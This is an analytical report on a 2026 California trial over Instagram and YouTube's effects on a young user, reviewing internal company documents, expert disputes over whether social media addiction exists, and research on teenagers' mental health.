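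Rachel Lanier told the Senate that "the ban was lifted", which is only partly right. Delouya and Duffy reported that Instagram again allowed filters that enlarged lips or slimmed noses, though it didn't recommend them, and still banned filters that promoted surgery, for example by adding scars where surgeons commonly operate. The filters that came back surely mattered more for a girl like Kaley, who was 14 at the time.

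Mosseri testified that he might have misread an email before he appeared to support restoring every filter, and that he stood by the final policy. He denied worrying about the stock price. Under friendlier questioning from Jones, he added that few people used filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they raised revenue (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Instagram Addiction Doesn’t Exist, According to App’s Top Executive*). Hegeman's concern about Asian markets shows that commercial considerations did come up, even if they didn't motivate Mosseri.

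Zuckerberg testified a week later that there wasn't enough evidence of harm, and that he had a "high bar" for blocking tools that let people express themselves. Lanier pointed out that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). Both sides could use Stewart's concession. Meta lacked proof, but a company can be negligent for ignoring a serious, unproven risk, particularly when the experts it consulted all agree about it.

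### Children under 13

Instagram's minimum age is 13, but the company did little to enforce the rule for most of the app's first decade. The app launched in 2010 and only began collecting users' ages in December 2019, according to an internal document that Rachel Lanier described. Even then, a child could enter a false birthday. Kaley joined at nine, in about 2015, when Instagram had no age check.

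In 2015, Meta estimated that more than four million children under 13 were using Instagram, including about 30% of American 10- to 12-year-olds. A 2018 presentation contained the line that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". In another, dated 13 December 2018, people who had joined Facebook at 11 had almost four times the long-term retention of those who had joined at 20. (WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) dates this document to 2020.) The difference shows why a company interested in growth might want 11-year-olds, though it doesn't show that joining young causes people to stay.

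When Lanier said that the 2018 presentation contradicted Zuckerberg's statements, Zuckerberg replied that Lanier was mischaracterising what he was saying. Zuckerberg said Meta had discussed building a version of Instagram for under-13s but never did. *Meta's Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that Instagram targets kids* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he also argued that phone makers should verify ages because app developers find it hard to do. The Daily Journal reported that he conceded that "a meaningful number" of young users could still get in by lying, and said of Meta's age checks, "I always wish we would have gotten there sooner".

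On 4 February 2020, a Meta employee emailed Nick Clegg, the company's vice president of global affairs, to ask whether it should build AI to detect children who had lied about their age. The employee called Meta's position "just indefensible", since it banned under-13s but had "no way of enforcing" the ban. The product organisation objected that it had more important work and couldn't spare the staff, and unless leadership insisted, it would leave the project until the law required it. In a separate email, Clegg told Zuckerberg and others that Meta had age limits that were "unenforced (unenforceable?)".

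The February email also discussed a proposal by Meta's growth team to test sign-up screens that used colour to steer people towards confirming that they were 13. The author recommended rejecting the idea as "too far from neutral", partly because it would undermine Meta's claim that the screen kept children out. Rachel Lanier presents this as proof that the company cared only about its legal exposure. That may be true, but the author still recommended against the manipulative design, and Lanier doesn't say that Meta ever adopted it.

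YouTube faced a similar accusation. At an August 2019 meeting about YouTube Kids, its separate app for young children, staff described the main site as "Focused on Tweens and Beyond", for ages eight and up. The company's rules required users to be at least 13 to have a main account. Kaley was about 13 by then, but she had been using the main site since she was six.

Lawyers also showed that Meta had encouraged "finstas", second accounts that teenagers hide from their parents. Brook Istook, a social media safety expert who testified for Kaley, said Meta had known about them since 2015 and had set up a project to increase their number by showing teenagers how to create accounts and switch between them (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Plaintiff Rests, Defense Begins Presenting Evidence in Social Media Addiction Trial*). Her testimony seems to undermine Meta's reliance on parental supervision.

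### Goals for time spent

In 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that he did not give Instagram's teams the goal of maximising time on the app. Lanier confronted him with emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages, including one with a target of 12%. Reports differ on that email's date and the target's timeframe. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) dates the email to 2015 and calls the figure a target for 2016, whereas Good Morning America described a 2016 email with a target spread over three years.

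Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have such goals and had dropped them. If so, the early emails don't contradict what he told Congress in 2021. Two later documents are harder to explain. One, from 2022, listed "milestones" for the average time people spent on Instagram each day, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said these were a "gut check" for senior managers, not goals. The other was Mosseri's review of his own performance in the second half of 2022. He wrote that his main aim was to keep Instagram "culturally relevant", which he measured by how long people used it and how much they shared, "particularly with teens". More ambitiously, he hoped people worldwide would come to spend longer on Instagram than on TikTok.

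A milestone for time spent seems little different from a goal for it. A Meta spokesperson later said, "We do not goal on teen time spent today", according to TechCrunch's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*. That could well be true of 2026 but not of 2022.

Questioned by Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt, Zuckerberg said that people who had a bad experience would leave, so more time spent was a side effect of a better service. He and Mosseri also said that teenagers bring in little money, and Zuckerberg put their share of Instagram's revenue at under 1%. But the retention slide suggests that Meta valued teenagers partly as future adult users, so the revenue they bring in now is a poor measure of their value to the company.

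YouTube openly aimed for people to watch a billion hours a day by 2016, up from 175 million when it presented the plan to staff in March 2013, and called this its "Big Hairy Audacious Goal". Lanier told jurors that Goodrow's pay had risen with Google's share price, so he had profited from the extra viewing. Goodrow replied that YouTube wanted to give people value. He also said that his own children watched five to six hours a day on the platforms and that it was "very good" for them, according to the ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6*. This suggests he meant what he said about YouTube, though it must have startled some jurors.

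### Staff who compared the apps to drugs

The most widely repeated line was "IG is a drug… We're basically pushers", from an internal Meta chat. Rachel Lanier quotes it alongside the trial exhibits but gives no date, author or exhibit number, so we can be less sure than with most of the other lines that the jury saw it in this form. She also quotes an employee saying that Mosseri "freaked out" when dopamine came up in a review. Employees might write such things because they are worried, or as a dark joke when they are bored, so it is hard to know how much weight the remarks deserve without the rest of the chat.

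The YouTube documents are older and more formal. In an email chain from 7 June 2012 about an app for video makers, someone described the goal as "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". In a February 2016 presentation, the team responsible for YouTube's main app said it aspired to make the app "addictive" and that the app "should compel users to come back more and more often". People in the technology business, like television critics, do use "addictive" as a compliment. Goodrow told the jury, "we don't want anybody to be addicted to anything". But a juror could take the sentence about compelling users at face value, as a description of what the team wanted the app to do to people, without believing that anyone at YouTube had a medical condition in mind.

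### Safety tools and Project MYST

Both companies said they had worked hard to protect children. Meta cited its parental controls and its Teen Accounts, which it introduced in 2024. These accounts are private by default and remind teenagers of time limits. YouTube cited viewing timers and prompts to take a break. Goodrow said the company had introduced them because children shouldn't lose sleep watching videos. Istook called such tools "Band-Aids" that left the underlying design unchanged.

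Mosseri said that "the Instagram Miss K.G. signed up for was very different" and carried fewer risks. That helps Meta if the riskier features came later. But it also means that many of the protections he was proud of did not exist when Kaley was nine, and she was already an adult when Teen Accounts arrived. Kimberly Pallen, a trial lawyer at Withers, found the company's account of steady improvement more persuasive and said it supported an argument that Meta had acted reasonably (Bansal, 2026, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*).

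Screen-time limits and break reminders don't help much when families have to turn them on and few do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reported that often fewer than 2% of under-18s had adopted these tools, and that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't opt in to "take a break" features. The institute drew these figures from documents in US litigation generally, so Kaley's jury may not have seen them.

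The jury heard about Project MYST, a study Meta conducted with the University of Chicago, according to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*. Meta's researchers surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers and linked their answers to their activity on Instagram. In a draft report dated March 2024, they found no association between parental supervision and how attentive or self-controlled teenagers felt about their use. Teenagers with more potentially problematic activity had parents who supervised them more. Teenagers in difficult circumstances were more likely to say they used Instagram out of habit or without intending to.

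Lanier told the jury that the study showed parents were powerless, and his daughter told the Senate that Instagram's design "overwhelms their efforts entirely". The study can't support those claims, because parents probably step in when they see a child constantly on a phone. One would therefore expect the heaviest users to be the most supervised even if supervision helped a bit. A fair reading is that the study gave Meta no good evidence that supervision worked, while the company was telling the public that parents had the tools to manage the problem. Mosseri recognised the project's name and said he generally supported research, but he couldn't remember any specifics.

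### The former employees

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director whom Meta had recruited to work on Instagram's well-being team, testified that he had taken evidence of harm at "staggering rates" to Mosseri, Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer. Zuckerberg did not reply. Béjar also said that Meta could have built effective AI safety systems with data it already collected, and that its existing tools did not protect children.

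Brian Boland, a former vice president who spent 11 years at Meta and helped build its advertising business, testified the day after Zuckerberg. He described "lockdowns", periods when Zuckerberg told the whole company to concentrate on one thing. Zuckerberg had called them over mobile phones and competition from Google, but never over user safety in Boland's time. Boland said Meta could have warned users whose habits looked risky, used AI to find and help teenagers in trouble, or tuned its algorithm away from maximising engagement.

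These accounts come from Rachel Lanier, who doesn't describe how Meta's lawyers cross-examined either man. Neither man could say what had happened to Kaley. Béjar's evidence is more useful than Boland's because it concerns a specific warning to named executives. Boland worked largely on advertising, so he was better placed to describe Meta's priorities than to say whether his alternatives would have worked.

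### Documents from other cases

Several well-known documents came out through other lawsuits or in reports that don't tie them to Kaley's trial, so they may not have influenced her jury. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's digest of the federal litigation, alleges that Google dropped features meant to protect sleep because the return on investment was too low. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* quotes a February 2016 email in which Zuckerberg worried that telling parents about teenagers' live videos would ruin the product. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors in New Mexico played Mosseri's deposition, in which he said that Meta would "prioritize safety over profits", and contrasted it with internal messages.

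In a January 2021 email, Max Eulenstein, a vice president of product at Meta, wrote that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as often as possible, but "that's exactly what our product teams are trying to do." TechCrunch quoted the email from newly released documents.

### What the documents could prove

Before the trial, Meta accused the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) of citing its documents selectively to build a misleading story. The lawyers did choose the most damaging pages from a very large collection, and a reader who sees only those pages can't tell how typical they are. This is a good reason to discount the jokes and loose remarks, but a weaker objection to the filter emails or the message to Clegg, where senior people discussed a known problem and what to do about it.

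Meta also complained that many of the documents are nearly ten years old. Their age made them more relevant in this case, because Kaley was a child ten years ago. Timing is a bigger problem for the newer exhibits, the chat about the algorithm and the draft MYST report. Both date from after July 2023, when she sued, so they provide little evidence of what Meta knew while there was still time to warn her.

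Judge Kuhl upheld the punitive damages in June, finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users" (quoted in Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026). She also found substantial evidence that YouTube had put its profits ahead of young users' safety. Internal documents are well suited to proving such conduct because they show what people knew and which options they rejected.

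Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement. The plaintiffs still had to prove that Meta had addicted users in a way the law recognises, and that this had caused Kaley's harm. An undated Meta diagram in evidence shows why causation was hard to prove. It identified girls, adolescents and people with existing mental health problems as being at higher risk, a description that fits Kaley. But it also showed social media use worsening mental health and poor mental health leading to more unhealthy use, so a girl's problems could have begun with either. Even Meta's experiment in which people stopped using Facebook could only measure an average effect. To decide what Instagram had done to Kaley, the jurors had to rely on her own testimony, her therapists and the hired experts.

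## Whether heavy social media use is an addiction

The two sides in Kaley's trial spent days disputing whether anyone can be addicted to an app. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who heads an addiction clinic at Stanford University, testified for Kaley on 10 February. She defined addiction as "continued, compulsive use of a substance or a behavior despite harm", according to Fox Business' *Stanford psychiatrist testifies in California trial*.

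By that definition, hours of use alone don't determine whether someone is addicted. A girl who scrolls for 90 minutes a night might be addicted if she has tried to stop, can't, and keeps falling asleep in class, while a boy who watches guitar lessons all Saturday and then goes out with his friends isn't.

### What clinicians look for

Lembke sorts the signs of addiction into "4 Cs", which Judge Kuhl quoted in *Social Media Cases* (2025), her Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on the expert witnesses. Control refers to using more than intended or failing to cut back. Compulsion is a preoccupation with using despite a conscious wish to abstain, and craving is a physical or mental state of wanting. Consequences are problems that result from use but don't deter it. Lembke adds tolerance, which is needing more to get the same effect, and withdrawal, which is distress on stopping. A patient doesn't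 need to have all six signs.

Defence lawyers tried to show that these criteria could classify any pleasure as an addiction. At her deposition, they asked Lembke about a man who runs every other day and gets irritable when work makes him miss a run. She said she wouldn't diagnose him with an addiction, because nothing suggested that his running was out of control or harmful, and irritability alone wasn't enough. She acknowledged that someone could possibly become addicted to Victorian novels. Swift (2026) reported in *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial* that Meta's lawyer brought up Lembke's own taste for vampire romances at trial.

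The lawyers had a point, since all of these signs are matters of degree. Lembke agreed that no brain scan or blood test can diagnose addiction. Clinicians therefore have to judge how severe the pattern is, but they diagnose depression in much the same way.

### What the diagnostic manuals include

The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual American psychiatrists use, doesn't list social media addiction at all. The American Psychiatric Association published the manual in 2013 and revised it in 2022. Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction among its full diagnoses. Internet gaming disorder is in a separate section for conditions that need more research.

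Meta emphasized this point. In his opening statement at the New Mexico trial, its lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors that the association had studied the question and decided that "social media addiction is not a thing". The association has never said so. It told Engadget that the absence of a listing "does not mean it doesn't exist" (*Meta really wants you to believe*), and its website has a page about the condition. Meta's lawyer in Los Angeles, Paul Schmidt, was more careful, acknowledging that many mental health professionals believe social media addiction can exist, according to Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026).

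Gaming disorder is an example of a diagnosis based on behaviour. The World Health Organization (WHO) included it in the eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which countries around the world use to record illness. WHO member states adopted the ICD-11 in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. To be diagnosed, a patient must have lost control over gaming, given it increasing priority over other activities, and continued or played more despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the patient's life and normally last at least a year. The ICD-11 doesn't require craving, tolerance or withdrawal.

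Espen Aarseth and colleagues opposed the gaming disorder diagnosis in a 2017 open debate paper. They argued that the evidence was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that the diagnosis would stigmatise children who simply played a lot. Supporters replied that clinics already had patients who needed treatment. Much the same argument is now going on about social media, which has no entry of its own in the ICD-11.

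Being left out of a diagnostic manual is therefore weak evidence that a condition doesn't exist. But without an entry, researchers have no agreed threshold for diagnosing it, so it is hard to say how many people have it.

### How a questionnaire scores a person

Most studies measure addiction with a short questionnaire. One of the best known is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which Cecilie Andreassen and colleagues developed in Norway. It has six questions about the past year, each scored from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30.

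| How often in the past year she has… | Symptom | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| spent a lot of time thinking about social media | Preoccupation | Often | 4 |
| felt an urge to use it more and more | Tolerance | Sometimes | 3 |
| used it to forget personal problems | Mood change | Very often | 5 |
| tried to cut down and failed | Loss of control | Rarely | 2 |
| become restless when she couldn't use it | Withdrawal | Often | 4 |
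| used it so much that her schoolwork suffered | Conflict | Rarely | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

Researchers' rules differ on whether 20 points puts her at risk. In *Problematic Social Media Use* (2017), a survey of Hungarian teenagers, Bányai and colleagues set the threshold at 19 and classed 4.5% of the teenagers as at risk. She would be at risk by that threshold, but not by the 24 points that Luo and colleagues (2021) used in China. Other researchers ignore the total and look for at least 3 points on four of the six questions. She meets that rule, but not a stricter version that requires 3 points on all six.

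She also got most of her points for thinking about social media, missing it and using it to cheer herself up. She usually succeeds when she tries to cut down, and her schoolwork is mostly fine, so a clinician who looks for loss of control and harmful consequences might well decide that she isn't addicted. A high score is a reason to assess someone more closely, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

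### How many people are addicted

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44, in a study described in Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). They measured symptoms with an Instagram version of the Bergen scale, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds*. Only 2% of the users had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction, although 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially.

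In this survey, 18% of people said they were addicted, but only 2% showed the signs on the Bergen scale. Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%, and we can learn little about children from this sample. The gap is still large, and it is awkward for Lembke, who told jurors that people can rarely identify their own addiction to social media. She could answer that the Bergen scale also relies on people's own answers and would miss anyone in denial.

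Anderson and Wood think the news media are partly responsible. They found 4,383 American news articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction", and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second study of 824 adult users, they prompted some participants to think of their own use as an addiction. Those participants felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the app more. This is a reason to use the word "addiction" carefully, even if some people are addicted.

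Estimates for young people are higher. In *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024), the WHO's European office reported that 11% of adolescents surveyed across 44 countries and regions showed signs of problematic use. The survey used a different scale, with nine questions.

Kaley's jury heard still higher figures. Luciano-Adams reported that Lembke said around 40% of patients at Stanford's clinic for adolescents in recovery now come in with social media addiction. Those patients already need an addiction clinic, so the figure can't be applied to teenagers in general. Dr Kara Bagot, Kaley's other main addiction expert, put the share at 25% to 30% of the nearly 12,000 young people in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American project on which she is an investigator.

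The best-known analysis of the ABCD data supports a more modest claim. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, Xiao, Meng, Brown and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 of the children from an average age of 10. The children answered questions about addictive use two, three and four years after joining, and the researchers grouped them by how their scores changed. Scores followed an increasing path for 31.3% of children for social media and 24.6% for mobile phones. The 31.3% isn't the share of children who were addicted, because a child's score can rise from low to middling without reaching a level that anyone would call addiction.

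Xiao and colleagues reported that children with increasing scores for social media had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85) compared with children whose scores stayed low. A smaller group whose scores rose to a high peak had 2.39 times the risk (1.66 to 3.43). If 4 in 100 low-scoring children behaved suicidally, for example, one would expect 8 or 9 in 100 to do so in the group with increasing scores. Suicidal thoughts were also more common among children with high or increasing scores.

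Total screen time at the start of the study didn't predict any of this. Many people took the paper to show that addiction matters and hours don't, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers measured screen time when the children were about 10, before many of them had social media, and addictive use two to four years later. The researchers also didn't assign children to patterns of use, which is a more serious problem because children who are already becoming suicidal may turn to their phones and find them hard to put down. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, J. John Mann, one of the paper's authors, called for controlled trials of ways to help and said nobody yet knows whether children need to lose access to screens or just have less of it.

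### Dopamine, coping and "problematic use"

Lembke explained to the jury how she thinks an app could addict someone. Highly stimulating features cause the brain to release dopamine, a chemical involved in its reward system. With repeated use, the brain compensates by making less dopamine and responding to it less. Eventually the user feels bad without the app and returns to it mainly for relief.

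This is a well-known account of drug addiction, but Lembke had to apply it to social media by analogy. She had no study that measured how much dopamine people release while using the apps, and Judge Kuhl ruled that she didn't need one. Gary Goldfield, another expert for the plaintiffs, cited brain scans in which likes and positive comments activated reward regions, in one study more strongly than money or tasty food did. This activity shows that people enjoy being liked, but it can't show that they are addicted, because most people who enjoy money and food aren't addicted to them.

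The defence's psychiatrist, Dr Sonia Krishna, said that teenagers who use social media too much are usually trying to cope with an underlying disorder. She told jurors that when she treats the disorder, the compulsive use usually goes away. She also objected to the word "addiction" as stigmatising and said psychiatrists speak of "use disorders" instead, Luciano-Adams reported. Lembke had made the same point about the DSM-5's wording in her report, so the choice of term doesn't show whether the condition exists. When Schmidt said that Bagot had never diagnosed an adolescent patient with social media addiction, Bagot replied that she typically doesn't tell children they have an addiction because she doesn't want them to feel stigmatised.

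Heavy social media use can be both a way of coping and an addiction. Many people start drinking to cope with depression and become dependent on alcohol. Krishna's account would count against addiction if treating the underlying problem reliably ended the heavy use, but her evidence for that came from her own practice. Much of Lembke's evidence also came from her own practice, where she sees the most severe cases.

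Mosseri told the jury that he didn't believe people could be clinically addicted to Instagram. He preferred the term "problematic use", which he defined as "spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about". Mark Lanier confronted him with a podcast interview in which he had said the opposite. Mosseri answered that he had probably used the word "too casually" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*). Luciano-Adams reported that Lanier also produced a 2021 article in which Mosseri had cited a study estimating that 210 million people had social media addiction.

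Mosseri's explanation is believable, since people do say they are addicted to a television series without meaning that they need a doctor. His definition of "problematic use" is less convincing, because researchers use the term for something more serious. Drew Cingel, an expert on children and media who prepared a report for the plaintiffs, defined it by signs such as lost sleep, a feeling of being unable to stop, and damaged relationships with parents or friends. Bagot treats the term as equivalent to addiction. Mosseri's definition covers anyone who regrets spending half an hour on an app, which makes problematic use seem much further from addiction than it is.

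Meta had worked for years on how it talked about addiction. Elena Davis, who managed user research at the company, testified by video about a presentation she gave soon after joining in 2018. In it, she disputed claims of social media addiction and suggested reframing the "addiction narrative". Lembke told jurors that Meta was "working hard not to call it addiction".

### Experiments on self-control and single features

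Clinicians can't observe what their patients would have done with a different app, but experiments can come closer to showing it.

In 2020, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for the experiment they published as *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid a randomly chosen group to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. That group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less on these apps than the other participants did, which suggests that part of the earlier use had been habit.

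Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave another group a tool for setting its own daily limits, but didn't pay it to use less. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People with full self-control would have had little need for the tool, since they could have stopped without it. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. This is evidence against the idea that people use these apps exactly as much as they want to. It doesn't mean that a third of users are ill, because the study was of ordinary adults and its economic model defines "addiction" as habit combined with poor self-control.

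Kaley's claim was about particular features, so the most relevant experiments change one feature and leave the rest alone. A defence lawyer asked Bagot at her deposition whether she knew of any study in which two groups saw the same posts and videos but had different features. She replied, "I can't name any offhand", and said that content and features were intertwined.

In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had American Netflix users turn autoplay off. The 76 participants had the same films and series to choose from, but they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. They disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. The experiment covered only Netflix, but YouTube's lawyers told the jury that YouTube and Netflix were alike.

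The evidence on notifications is mixed. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people in India to different notification schedules. Those who got notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones, while those who got none felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2024), Dekker and colleagues had people disable notifications for a week and found no drop in screen time or phone checking; people with a strong habit probably check their phones without being prompted.

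The evidence on infinite scroll is thin. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) compared it with a feed that required people to react to each post before seeing the next. People remembered more of the posts when they had to react, although most found the interface frustrating. This fits Kaley's description of being carried along by a feed. But the study had only 30 participants, and reacting to a post would itself help people remember it.

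In the largest test, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch thousands of consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Over three months, those users spent substantially less time on both platforms than people who kept the usual ranking. However, reordering the feed also put different posts at the top, so the experiment changed what people saw as well as how the app delivered it.

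The autoplay and ranking results, if accurate, support the plaintiffs' claim that design can keep people on an app longer. They are much weaker evidence of addiction, because the researchers measured time spent rather than craving or harm, and didn't test children.

### Why Kaley didn't need a diagnosis

The jury didn't have to decide whether social media addiction is a real disorder. The questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's liability forms were about negligence, warnings and harm, not addiction. A juror could agree with Krishna that Kaley was a heavy user rather than an addict, and still find that Instagram's design had made her anxiety worse. As an example of harm without addiction, Cingel said at his deposition that even two minutes of use a day might be harmful if the timing interfered with sleep.

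Meta's spokesperson accepted this test, telling Scripps News that the question was whether Instagram had been a substantial factor in Kaley's "mental health struggles".

California law also lets juries award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. At a hearing in October 2025, a defence lawyer argued that only an expert could identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Judge Kuhl asked how the law could distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who doesn't, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

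The claim of addiction still helped Kaley's lawyers explain why she didn't just put the phone down. It also helped them connect autoplay or a notification to years of depression. When Judge Kuhl upheld the verdict in June 2026, she found substantial evidence that the design features had caused Kaley's "harms (including social media addiction)", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She treated addiction as one injury among several, so on appeal the companies would probably need to do more than show that "addiction" was the wrong word.

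## Research on social media and teenagers' mental health

Most researchers study whether social media makes teenagers in general more depressed or anxious, and by how much, whereas Kaley's jurors had to decide what two apps had done to one girl. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of thousands of teenagers, followed thousands of them for years, and paid adults to quit social media. Many report a small harmful effect, but researchers disagree sharply about whether it is real and whether it matters.

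### What a small effect means

Researchers usually express these effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically fall from the average. Suppose 1,000 teenagers take a mood test with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, where higher scores mean a happier mood. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 680 of the teenagers score between 40 and 60. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is half a point on this test.

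Most teenagers wouldn't notice a half-point drop in mood, but it matters more near the bottom of the scale. Suppose a counsellor worries about the 100 teenagers with the lowest scores, which are those below about 37. If everyone's score dropped by half a point, 109 teenagers would be below that line.

| Effect in standard deviations | Points each teenager loses | Teenagers below 37, out of 1,000 |
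|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 109 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 119 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 151 |

An increase of nine unhappy teenagers per 1,000 would be hard to notice in a school, but it would amount to about 225,000 across the United States, which has about 25 million people aged 12 to 17.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two things go together, with 0 meaning that they don't. If hours online and depression have a correlation of 0.1, heavy users are slightly more depressed on average, but a particular girl's screen time is a poor predictor of her mood. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with the other, which here is 1%. A correlation can't show whether scrolling makes girls unhappy, unhappy girls scroll more, or a miserable home causes both.

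### Surveys that follow teenagers over time

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published probably the best-known evidence that people were worrying too much about teenagers' technology use. They took three large surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers and analyzed them in thousands of ways, to check that the result didn't depend on their own choices. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would barely help predict how she feels.

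The 0.4% is the share of the variation in teenagers' well-being that is associated with their use of digital technology, including television, games and computers as well as social media. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, though people often misread it as the amount of happiness that teenagers lose. An expert who commented on the paper for the Science Media Centre pointed out that it measured only time, so an afternoon of homework on a computer counted the same as scrolling through posts at 10 pm.

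Researchers have since tried to get better evidence by surveying the same children every year and comparing each child's answers over time. For example, they check whether a girl who normally spends an hour a day on social media, but spends two hours one year, is more depressed than usual the next year. This method controls for lasting differences between children, such as a nervous temperament, but not for other things that change at the same time, such as her parents getting divorced.

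*How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, who were about 12 and a half when the surveys began in 2021. In the first year, pupils who spent more time on social media tended to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression, with a correlation of 0.24 among girls and 0.10 among boys. But pupils who used social media more than usual one year did not have more symptoms than usual the next year. The researchers concluded that their findings don't support the common view that technology is a major cause of teenagers' difficulties.

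Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their yearly surveys would miss harm that comes and goes within weeks. The surveys also relied on pupils' estimates of their own use and didn't distinguish between platforms.

American data point the other way. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 children in the ABCD Study, the project that Xiao and colleagues used to study addictive use. The children were 9 or 10 at the start and averaged seven minutes a day on social media; three years later they averaged 73 minutes. Their use in the first year didn't predict later symptoms, but in the second and third years, children whose use rose above their own usual level had more depressive symptoms a year later. An increase of one standard deviation in use predicted symptoms 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations higher. Depressed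 children did not go on to use social media more, which counts against the idea that the link exists only because unhappy children turn to social media.

The American children were younger, and their parents rated their symptoms, whereas the Manchester pupils rated their own. The two teams also interpret effect sizes differently. Nagata and colleagues call 0.07 a medium effect because it is typical of this kind of research. Cheng and colleagues accept an argument, developed partly by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, that anything below 0.10 is probably meaningless because unrelated things often correlate that strongly in large surveys. By that standard, the American effects are probably meaningless too. But the results also differ, since the Manchester estimate for girls was almost exactly zero.

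The most worrying recent results come from Melbourne. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) analysed annual surveys of 1,195 young people aged 12 to 19, comparing those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, the share with high depressive symptoms was 6.3 percentage points higher among the heavier users (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). That implies roughly 28% instead of 22%, or a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. For girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was 10.8 points, though the interval was wide (2.7 to 18.9). The results for anxiety were inconclusive overall.

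Vijayakumar and colleagues adjusted for earlier depression, bullying, parental support and sleep to account for several alternative explanations. But 79% of participants had at least one missing answer, which the researchers had to estimate, and heavy users may differ from light users in ways the study did not record.

The Melbourne researchers found the largest risks at ages 12 and 13, for both boys and girls. They didn't examine use before 12, so their results can't show whether Kaley's much earlier start put her at even greater risk. The ABCD Study included nine-year-olds and found no link at that age, but hardly any of them used social media the way she did.

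In *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues (2026) studied whether social media use was linked to later symptoms of depression and anxiety in a cohort of London schoolchildren. In its announcement, *Children's extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety*, Imperial College London said they had found a link. But Mireille Toledano, a senior member of the team, said in the same announcement that there wasn't enough evidence that social media "by itself is harmful for children".

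### Experiments in which people quit

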